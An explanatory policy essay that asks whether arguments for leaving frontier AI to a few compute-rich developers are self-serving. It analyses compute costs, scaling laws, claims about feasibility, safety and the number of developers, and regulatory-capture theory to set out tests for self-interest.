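# Are compute-based arguments for concentrating frontier AI self-serving, and how could one tell?

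## Compute, frontier developers and the charge of self-interest

Some AI developers and policy writers argue that only organisations with very large computing resources can build the most advanced AI systems, or can build them safely. If they are right, governments should expect only a handful of developers, and perhaps should want no more than that. Critics reply that the argument protects the firms that make it. The dispute intensified in September 2026, after the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, warned that the most advanced American models had become dangerous and asked for regulation and for independent testing before release.

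One reply came on 13 September from Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer that sells AI systems to banks, telecoms networks and defence ministries. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez attacked the "self-serving framework" of the big labs, which wanted competition law relaxed so that they could agree among themselves on safety and the pace of development. He called this a cartel, though he accepted that AI needs guardrails and disputed only who should write them. He compared it to two earlier cases. In 1975, on his account, the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms to rate bonds and never published the criteria for a fourth to qualify; 25 years later there were still three, and they went on to give subprime mortgage securities their top grade. In 1985 European car makers lobbied for a sweeping waiver from competition law, arguing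 that modern cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them. The car makers are the closer parallel, because they too used technical difficulty to argue for a say over who may take part.

The same charge has come from both left and right. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the large developers' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wanted regulation but did not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, said heavier regulation would likely entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. It called this regulatory capture, the steering of public rules away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry.

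### What compute is, and what it buys

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. (FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed.) In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that rattled stock markets in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. For OpenAI's o1, which R1 nearly matched on some benchmarks, Epoch AI gives a figure ten times as large and calls it a speculative guess.

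Such numbers mean little until they turn into money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this conversion:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most FLOP the chip could perform per second, utilisation is the fraction of that peak a real training run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The Nvidia chip they assume has a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 11 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for about 47 days. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs roughly $22 million. Both the utilisation and the price are within the ranges they use for ordinary training. Across those ranges, the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million, so a FLOP count gives only a rough estimate of cost.

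Developers pay for larger runs because larger runs have tended to produce better models, and because the improvement is fairly predictable. Kaplan and colleagues described the regularity in 2020, in plots that the programming podcast CoRecursive reproduces. They measured a model's test loss, meaning its error when it predicts text that it did not see in training, and found that loss falls as a power law in compute, in the amount of data and in the number of parameters. For compute alone, a relation of this kind looks like

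loss = a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, and a and b are constants that come from fitting the curve to experiments. Under a power law, multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. If b were 0.05, say, ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 11%, and the next 11% would take ten times more again. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. They let a developer forecast from small runs what a big one will deliver, which makes it easier to justify spending the money. They also mean that each equal step costs a multiple of the one before.

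Lower loss is not the same as useful ability, but the two have moved together well enough that Epoch AI takes "scaling compute builds better models" as the one lesson of the past decade in AI. However, a scaling law describes a given way of training. A better method can reach the same loss with less compute, and a large run can waste compute. Epoch AI thinks, for example, that Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, were probably inefficient for their size.

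Strictly defined, training compute covers only the run that produces the released model. Developers spend far more on the work before it, including small-scale trials of new methods, synthetic data, and models that never ship. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which roughly 10% went to final training runs. They found a similar pattern in the stock-market filings of two much smaller Chinese developers, where final runs took about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of computing operations is probably somewhat lower than their share of spending.

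The other large use of compute is serving customers, or inference. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and development (R&D) and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion.

These uses are easy to confuse, which matters when estimating what a rival would have to spend. Someone who says that frontier AI costs billions usually means the whole research programme, or the data centres used to answer customers' queries. A rival who already knows which methods work might skip much of the experimenting and pay mostly for the final run. Denain and Wu raise this possibility, but their data do not settle it. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits the idea, but Z.ai's share does not,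 and the data cover only three companies.

### Who the frontier developers are

The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached by a given date. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near that level. Epoch AI tracks five such organisations and estimates how much computing capacity each was using at the end of 2025. It measures this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same capacity.

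| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (which makes Grok) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

This ranks compute, and a ranking of models may differ. The frontier has to be defined by capability, because if "frontier" meant "has the most compute", the claim that only the compute-rich can reach it would be true by definition.

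The order changes when the measure is capability. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis keeps an index for comparing models over time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models on this index on 3 December 2026, with a score of 368. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through its developer. The other main developers of closed models are OpenAI, with its GPT-6 line, and Google, with Gemini 4.

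Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The strongest on Raschka's date was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 337. Next among the models he compares was Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, at 323. The other developers that recur are DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks (work a model does on its own over many steps) that had built Anthropic's revenue.

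It is debatable whether Moonshot is a frontier developer. It is absent from the table of compute, but its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored well on release in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, using a different scale, gave the model 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. On Raschka's measure, it trails the closed frontier by about three months. Whether that counts as "near" depends on how much a three-month lead is worth, and people who want few developers tend to answer differently from people who want many.

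The labels "open" and "closed" describe releases more reliably than they describe companies. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published an essay titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next model closed and release open versions "eventually", and the Chinese company Alibaba was also leaning towards closed releases. Amazon gives away the weights of Ergo and has a large investment in Anthropic, which sells closed models.

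### The money involved

Cloud companies build most of the data centres. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists their planned capital spending for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. According to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026), the four together should spend more than $720 billion, nearly three times as much as two years earlier. Much of this capacity will serve ordinary cloud customers and other products, so the total overstates the cost of being at the frontier.

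The developers' own compute spending is a better guide. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, and has promised between $542 billion and $567 billion for future compute and infrastructure. The Anthropic figures come from its stock-market prospectus, as reported in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

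OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from companies with interests of their own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each supply Anthropic with compute, have invested in it, buy its models and compete with it. Nvidia, whose chips fill many of these companies' data centres, gains whenever people believe that capability takes compute, whether few or many laboratories buy the chips. Interests therefore do not divide neatly between a few developers and everyone else.

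### Whether the argument is true, and whether its makers mean it

Calling an argument self-serving conflates whether it is true with whether the people who make it believe it. Here, the first question is whether the frontier really takes that much compute and whether large developers are in fact safer. The two questions can have different answers. A chief executive may sincerely believe that small teams cannot reach the frontier, and be wrong because a method exists that needs less compute. Another may say the same thing only to discourage competitors, and happen to be right.

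In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its ability to build frontier models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". In a policy debate, this claim makes the company look good because it implies that few can follow, but in a prospectus it discloses a risk that the business could fail for lack of chips. Anthropic's willingness to make the claim where it could deter investors is some evidence of sincerity, though perhaps not much, since investors may also infer that new rivals will struggle to enter the market. The claim is weak evidence that a smaller developer could not do the same work with less compute, because it concerns what Anthropic needs.

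*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) is the bluntest defence of the companies' sincerity. Alexander rejects as clearly false three suspicions about why the companies talk up danger, namely to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract from nearer harms, or to achieve regulatory capture, which he takes to be the most popular story. Part of his evidence is a 62-page transcript of an October 2013 conversation in which Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, discussed the danger of superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry.

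Amodei's worry about AI is older than his financial interest in it, so the worry cannot have grown out of that interest. This is good evidence that he means what he says about danger, but it doesn't show whether he is right. It also doesn't fully answer the charge of self-interest, which extends to the belief that a few organisations with the most compute ought to build AI. A person can believe for disinterested reasons that AI could be catastrophic, and later adopt this further belief, in good faith, because it suits them.

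The companies' own replies also mostly concern their sincerity. In a report carried by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain from their warnings, and pointed to the coming midterm elections and the money that stock-market listings would bring. Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI noted that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. If accurate, both answers make the warnings look less like a sales pitch, but they are not evidence about whether a world with five frontier developers is safer than one with fifty.

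Critics have financial interests too. Gomez competes with the companies he accuses, and standards they write could raise Cohere's costs or shut it out of contracts. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on deep learning, says he is not worried about the catastrophes that Amodei describes, but Alexander points out that he also runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a claim, it would discredit theirs as well as Anthropic's. It does justify giving less weight to a party's word and more to evidence the party does not control. Both the truth of a claim and the sincerity of the person making it need to be tested in this way, with the same tests for everyone who has money at stake.

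## The arguments for leaving advanced AI to a few developers

The case for leaving advanced AI to a few developers combines three claims about the world with a conclusion about policy. Each claim calls for different evidence, so nobody can test the case as a whole. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. Only organisations with very large compute can build frontier models (the feasibility claim).
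2. Well-resourced developers are more likely than others to build and run such models safely (the safety claim).
3. A small number of developers makes the world safer, because governments can oversee them more easily and they race each other less (the fewness claim).
4. Therefore only a few organisations should build the most advanced AI, and public policy should keep it that way.

Any one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. Only the feasibility claim is true if just five companies can buy enough compute to reach the frontier, but those five are no more careful than anyone else and cut their testing short to beat each other to market. Only the safety claim is true if someone publishes a training method cheap enough for a university department to reach the frontier, and large companies are still the more careful developers, but the newcomers catch enough of the large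 companies' mistakes to leave the world no worse off. Only the remaining claim is true if small developers are as able and as careful as large ones, but each extra developer adds to the pressure to release early. The world would then be safer with five developers, even if all five were small.

### Who can reach the frontier

The feasibility claim starts from scaling laws. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei cited them as his reason to think that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners might be only a year or two away. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) pointed out that training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, which left a lot of room to spend more. To conclude from these points that only large organisations can compete, one must also assume that nothing else, such as a better method or better data, makes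 up for a shortage of compute, and that a newcomer cannot raise the money to rent enough of it.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in July 2025 that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and come from "a relatively small number of actors", which in the United States means five to ten firms. This comes close to saying that nobody else could build frontier systems, but it is a weaker claim because it covers only who builds them now.

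Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that training compute will remain a reliable way to identify the most capable models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1 alongside o1-mini, a far smaller model that could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. They would therefore regulate companies, perhaps according to their annual spending on research or compute, rather than models according to training compute. The example suggests a more defensible version of the feasibility claim, which is that a frontier model may be small but discovering how to make it takes a large organisation.

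The developers themselves have often described the barrier as falling. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said the development of AI far more capable than human experts would be hard to stop, partly because "the cost to build it decreases each year" and the number of groups building it was growing fast. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling about 40-fold a year, but did not specify whether it meant the cost of training or of use. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) referred to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI".

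A low barrier to entry helps a company justify building a technology it calls dangerous, since abstaining achieves little if others will build it anyway. A high barrier helps the same company when it talks to investors. Both barriers can exist at once, because the cost of any given capability can fall while the cost of being first rises. Suppose the cost of a given capability falls tenfold a year. A model that takes $1 billion to train today would take $10 million in two years, which many more organisations could afford, but by then the leaders would have spent their billions on something better. Followers may also save money by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. So the feasibility claim can be true of the frontier but, after a delay, false of every particular capability, including the dangerous ones.

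### Why safety research might need frontier models

The simple safety argument is that a rich developer can pay for more testing, better security and more safety staff. Anthropic made a more specific argument in March 2023, when it said that a major reason it exists is its belief that "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems".

The argument begins with method. Science advances quickly only in close contact with the thing it studies, so safety research should consist largely of experiments on real models. That alone would allow experiments on small, cheap models. Anthropic thought these could not do the job, because large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes through sudden and unpredictable changes. It added four more direct reasons:

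- Many of the most serious dangers might arise only in systems near human level, and researchers without such systems can make little progress on them.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers in the light of written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge.
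- The concern is with future models, so researchers have to learn how methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

Anthropic concluded that the research requires an institution that can work with large models and also prioritizes safety. It admitted that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

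I find no obvious flaw in the four reasons, but they show only that safety researchers need access to frontier models.

An outsider with deep enough access to a frontier model could do much of the same work as its developer, and Anthropic now accepts a version of this view. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed the company to giving outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, employee-like access that extends to its training processes. Open-weight models offer another route, since the best of them trail the closed frontier by only about three months on Raschka's measure. Neither route fully replaces building a model, because outside evaluators do not decide what the company trains, and experiments on training large models need a lot of compute whoever runs them.

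Developers that can do safety research also may not act on it. Anthropic argues that some of this research requires compute, but that isn't enough to support the safety claim that developers with the compute tend to be safer.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pausing in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of those models (whether they reliably do what their developers intend) was like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He calls today's models a gold mine of insight. This supports Anthropic's view that the worst problems show up only in capable systems. But it also suggests that researchers could learn less about those problems from the frontier models of 2023, which Anthropic then thought it necessary to work on, than the company's argument implied. And if current models are so informative, researchers can learn a lot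 before anyone trains a stronger one. Amodei roughly agrees, and thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

By November, Amodei was giving more weight to setting an example. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits choose Anthropic because of it, and competitors copy it. He says this works better when Anthropic is ahead, though it works to some extent from behind, and he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic thereby also induces others to race to superintelligence. If Anthropic's own standards are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, getting competitors to copy them is not worth inducing that race.

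Amodei's premise is that the risks of AI depend "heavily on the choices made by the people who ...". If so, safety depends on how careful developers are, and a careful small developer would meet the standard as well as a careful large one.

### Why a smaller number might be safer

Training a frontier model costs far more than running one, so many more people can afford to misuse such a model than to create it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) builds its case on this difference. It warns that once a dangerous model spreads, through open release, theft or imitation, it may reach "unregulable actors like criminals and adversary governments". It therefore argues that legal duties should start with the developer, before release. It proposes safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, with licences for deploying and perhaps developing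 frontier models as one option. To identify these models, it suggests an initial threshold of around 10^26 FLOP of training compute. A run of that size costs about $220 million at $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation.

Many of the paper's 24 authors had ties to AI companies. Four listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind and one Microsoft, and another had worked as a contractor for OpenAI. One came from Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, whose chief executive now attacks the large developers' framework. According to a note on the paper, authorship does not imply that the authors or their employers endorse every claim.

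The paper favours large developers less than its list of authors might suggest. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and called open-sourcing potentially "an important public good". They also wanted the scope of regulation to depend on more than compute, since good data and new algorithms can produce leading models too. They treated the small number of developers as a fact that makes oversight practical, which leaves open whether the number should stay small.

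OpenAI came closer to arguing that only a few developers should build advanced AI in a 2023 post. It called for "some degree of coordination among the leading development efforts", either through a government project that would absorb many of them or through an agreed limit on how fast capability may grow each year. It also proposed an international inspectorate, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee every effort above a threshold of capability or compute. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits. Small developers would therefore be exempt, but any that tried to catch up with the leaders would have to cross the threshold and become subject to oversight.

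Numbers matter to coordination for a simple reason. If an agreement works only when every developer keeps it, and each keeps it independently with probability p, then it holds with probability

p^n

where n is the number of developers. With p at 0.95, an agreement among five developers holds 77% of the time, and one among fifty only 8%. Real developers do not decide independently, because each watches what the others do. The result is also very sensitive to p. If inspections and penalties raised it to 0.99, an agreement among fifty would hold 61% of the time, so better enforcement can do much of the work of smaller numbers.

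Frontier AI has only a few developers, yet they still face pressure to race. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". More developers might increase this pressure, but a handful is evidently enough to produce it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, and did not ask for fewer developers.

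The companies' recent proposals likewise aim to coordinate the existing developers. Amodei wants frontier companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult, and Amodei reportedly wants a waiver from US antitrust law (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Altman suggested in an interview that a coordinated plan might come soon (Oreskovic 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). On 30 November OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, arguing that cautious developers would otherwise fall behind. It did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

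An agreement among American companies leaves out their Chinese competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement. If Lifland is right, cutting the number of American developers would achieve little by itself, though it might make an international deal easier to negotiate.

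### From "can" to "should"

A rule that only a few organisations may build frontier models has an effect only if others could build them. Anyone who wants the rule must therefore believe that others can or will be able to, and has to base the case on the safety and fewness claims. The feasibility claim, that only a few organisations can build such models, still helps regulators identify whom to inspect.

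The safety and fewness claims concern accidents, misuse and racing. But leaving advanced AI to a few developers also gives those developers power over everyone else. Let A(n) be the expected harm from accidents and misuse when there are n frontier developers, and P(n) the expected harm from concentrated power, including higher prices and less choice. Then five developers are better than fifty only if

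A(50) − A(5) > P(5) − P(50)

The fewness claim is that the left side is greater than zero. Anyone who prefers five developers must also think the left side is greater than the right side. That requires a value premise about how to weigh a lower chance of catastrophe against a greater chance that a few companies dominate everyone else, so two people who agree on every probability could still disagree.

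In public, the heads of the large developers take the danger of concentrated power seriously. Kanchwala, in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, reports that in September 2026 Altman named it as one of two ways AI could go catastrophically wrong, the other being loss of control. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with helping to "prevent a concentration of power". In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, worried that AI cannot "safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". These statements are easy to make. Altman, for instance, opposes letting any single laboratory or country accumulate outsized power, but five laboratories could share that power without contradicting his statement.

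A sound argument for leaving advanced AI to a few developers would not show that they should be the current ones. A government that accepted the argument could choose developers by their safety records or build a public laboratory. It could also conclude that nobody should develop advanced AI. Anthropic allowed for this possibility in 2023, writing that if controlling AI more capable than people proves impossible, "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems".

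### What the developers say and what critics attribute to them

The best-known statement of the view that only a few developers should build advanced AI comes from a critic of it. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told reporters in Paris that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it", and so expensive that nobody else should. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says*, also printed Anthropic's reply. A spokesperson said that Amodei had never claimed that "only Anthropic" could build safe and powerful AI, and that he had argued for a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic too.

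The denial answers what Huang said, but it leaves open whether Amodei thinks only a few companies should build advanced AI. Huang's remarks deserve the same scrutiny, because Nvidia gains if people believe many organisations should build AI, just as Anthropic gains if they believe few can. Huang said that safe development happens "in the open", and on the same trip Nvidia announced a partnership with the French developer Mistral and promised European start-ups an end to their chip shortage.

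Anthropic now asks for regulation of whoever reaches the frontier. In June 2026 Amodei proposed compulsory third-party testing for models above a compute threshold, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas. In November 2025 OpenAI said that most developers and open-source models should face minimal extra regulation, and that frontier developers should agree on shared safety principles. In September 2026 Altman added that these developers need not wait for an antitrust exemption to start.

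None of these proposals says that only a few developers should build advanced AI. Critics infer this from what the proposals would do, as Gomez did when he called coordination among the large developers a cartel. The inference may still be correct, since a rule can keep competitors out whether or not that is its stated purpose. But supporting it requires evidence about the effects of the rules and the conduct of the companies, not just quotations.

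### Observations that would count for or against each claim

| Claim | What we would observe if it were true | What we would observe if it were false |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: only organisations with very large compute can build frontier models | For years, every model at the frontier comes from an organisation among the largest users of compute. Skilled teams that know the methods but lack the compute fall short. | An organisation with a small fraction of the leaders' total compute reaches the frontier without distilling a leader's model. |
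| Safety: well-resourced developers are more likely to build and run such models safely | Among developers of similarly capable models, the richer ones have fewer serious incidents, find more dangers before release and more often hold models back. | Smaller developers of similarly capable models do as well or better, or the richer ones find dangers and release anyway. |
| Fewness: a small number of developers makes the world safer | When the number of frontier developers falls, they test for longer, keep their agreements and hide less from regulators. | A handful of developers still cut testing short to beat each other, resist oversight together, or lose their lead to developers outside the agreement. |
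| From "can" to "should": the gain in safety outweighs the harm of concentrated power | Evidence can show how much risk falls and how much power the few acquire. Weighing one against the other takes a value judgement. | The same evidence could show that the gain in safety is close to zero, in which case the case for a few developers fails on any weighting. |

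## What would make an argument self-serving, and which tests can show it

When Gomez called the large developers' framework "self-serving", he could have meant any of four things:

- The speaker gains if others believe the claim (benefit).
- The speaker believes the claim because of the gain (motivated reasoning).
- The speaker does not believe the claim (insincerity).
- The speaker applies the claim where it helps and drops it where it costs (selective use).

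Benefit is the easiest to establish but the least informative, since almost everyone who sells something gains when people think well of it. Motivated reasoning is hard to detect, even in oneself. Someone whose shares would lose value if small teams could build frontier models may look harder for flaws in the evidence that they can than in the evidence that they can't, without ever lying. Insincerity requires people to say something they don't believe. Selective use is possible even when every statement is defensible. For example, a developer might tell the public that others will soon build the technology anyway, and tell investors that hardly anyone can. Even if both claims were true, the developer would be choosing which one to tell each audience.

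Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, draw similar distinctions in how companies talk about safety. A pretextual argument hides the speaker's real motive. "Washing" exaggerates or conceals what a practice does. Framing, which is subtler, highlights some facts to favour one interpretation.

None of the four makes the claim false. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. An insurance agent on commission may tell a homeowner that the house is on a flood plain without believing it, and the house may still be on one. Selective use comes closest to refuting something because it can expose two statements that can't both be true, but it doesn't show which one is false.

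A speaker's interest matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word. That word is evidence for a claim to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to make the claim if it were true than if it were false. Suppose the probability that a disinterested engineer would say small teams cannot reach the frontier is 0.8 if that is true and 0.2 if it is false. Hearing the engineer say so should multiply the odds that it is true by four. A company that profits from the claim might make it with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false, so the company's word multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. If the same company said that small teams *can* reach the frontier, the odds that they cannot would fall to a quarter of what they were (0.05 ÷ 0.2, assuming the company always says one or the other).

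A speaker's stake in a claim reduces the weight of their testimony towards zero, but does not make it evidence for the opposite. A listener who learns of the stake should return to what they believed before hearing the testimony. The stake hardly matters when listeners can check the claim themselves. If a company publishes an experiment that outsiders can repeat, its motive for publishing has no bearing on the result, though it may have influenced which experiments the company did not publish.

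### Why companies might ask for rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it mainly benefits them. An industry may want four things from the state: money, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products (or in favour of complementary ones), and help with fixing prices. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, because it would have to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer.

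Stigler's example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive, but refiners would have had to split the cash with new entrants. The official reason for the quota was national defence, to secure an adequate domestic supply of oil in wartime. Stigler replied that a tariff would have served that purpose more economically, because the treasury would have kept the profits from excluding foreign oil.

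Truck weight limits in the early 1930s illustrate the same point. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railways. The number of stations a truck serves has no bearing on how much it wears the road. Across all the states, however, limits were looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if legislators worried about road damage. They were also looser where farms had many trucks and where the railways mostly made long hauls, on which trucks were weaker competitors. Both public purposes and private interests seem to have shaped these laws.

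The largest firms do not always gain the most from regulation. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more political influence than their output would suggest.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now associate it with the idea. An anniversary essay in ProMarket credits Stigler with making it normal to look for business influence behind regulation, but finds his evidence crude and his phrase "as a rule" an overclaim. Within about a decade of the article, the United States had removed many of its controls on entry and prices in trucking, airlines and telecommunications. It is hard to see why incumbents strong enough to obtain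 those controls would have allowed their removal.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, added in 1983 that industries often have respectable allies. His example was laws in the American South that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained a day without legal competition. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state publicly for voting for the laws.

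The think tank R Street applies this to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that companies may share their concerns. But it argues that the outcome is the same as if the industry had lobbied for the rules directly, because compliance costs fall hardest on small firms and newcomers. Large developers have a motive to favor such rules, since they compete fiercely with one another and costly rules would slow their challengers.

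Yandle's story doesn't settle whether the Baptists were right about alcohol. It also fits frontier developers awkwardly, because the same company can employ people with each motive. A safety researcher at Anthropic may want a testing law because of what the models can do, while a colleague in sales sees that a smaller competitor would struggle to comply.

### What it takes to show capture

The fact that a rule burdens small firms is poor evidence that anyone intended it to. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Sam Peltzman's milder version of the theory, in which rules that do some good can still favour large firms because compliance has high fixed costs. American drug companies have to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which an established firm can afford more easily than a small innovator. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks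 safer, and many smaller banks left the market.

Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, calls capture a "much-abused" idea and asks for more rigour in its use. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, supply a standard. On their definition, the shift away from the public interest must be consistent or repeated, and must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

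1. Offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

An industry may benefit from a rule by accident, through a regulator's mistake or as a by-product of serving the public, so the benefit alone doesn't show that an argument for the rule is self-serving. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning of a "lurking danger of tautology". All regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will always find some.

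Even a damning document may prove little. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which oversaw the railways. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied "the popular clamor" for supervision, that its supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would come to share the railways' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one potentially interested observer predicted. A leaked email in which an AI lobbyist hoped that a bill would hurt competitors would be good evidence of intent, but it would have the same limitation.

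Critics of the large AI developers are still far from meeting this standard. Gomez, for example, would have to say which guardrails a disinterested regulator would choose and how the developers' version differs. A proposal that no government has adopted cannot meet the second requirement, so it can at most be evidence of attempted capture.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same book, set this out as a simple sum. Let B be the benefits of a rule, K its ordinary costs, and C the further loss that capture causes. If any rule with a positive net benefit is worth having, a captured rule is still worth having as long as

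B − K − C > 0

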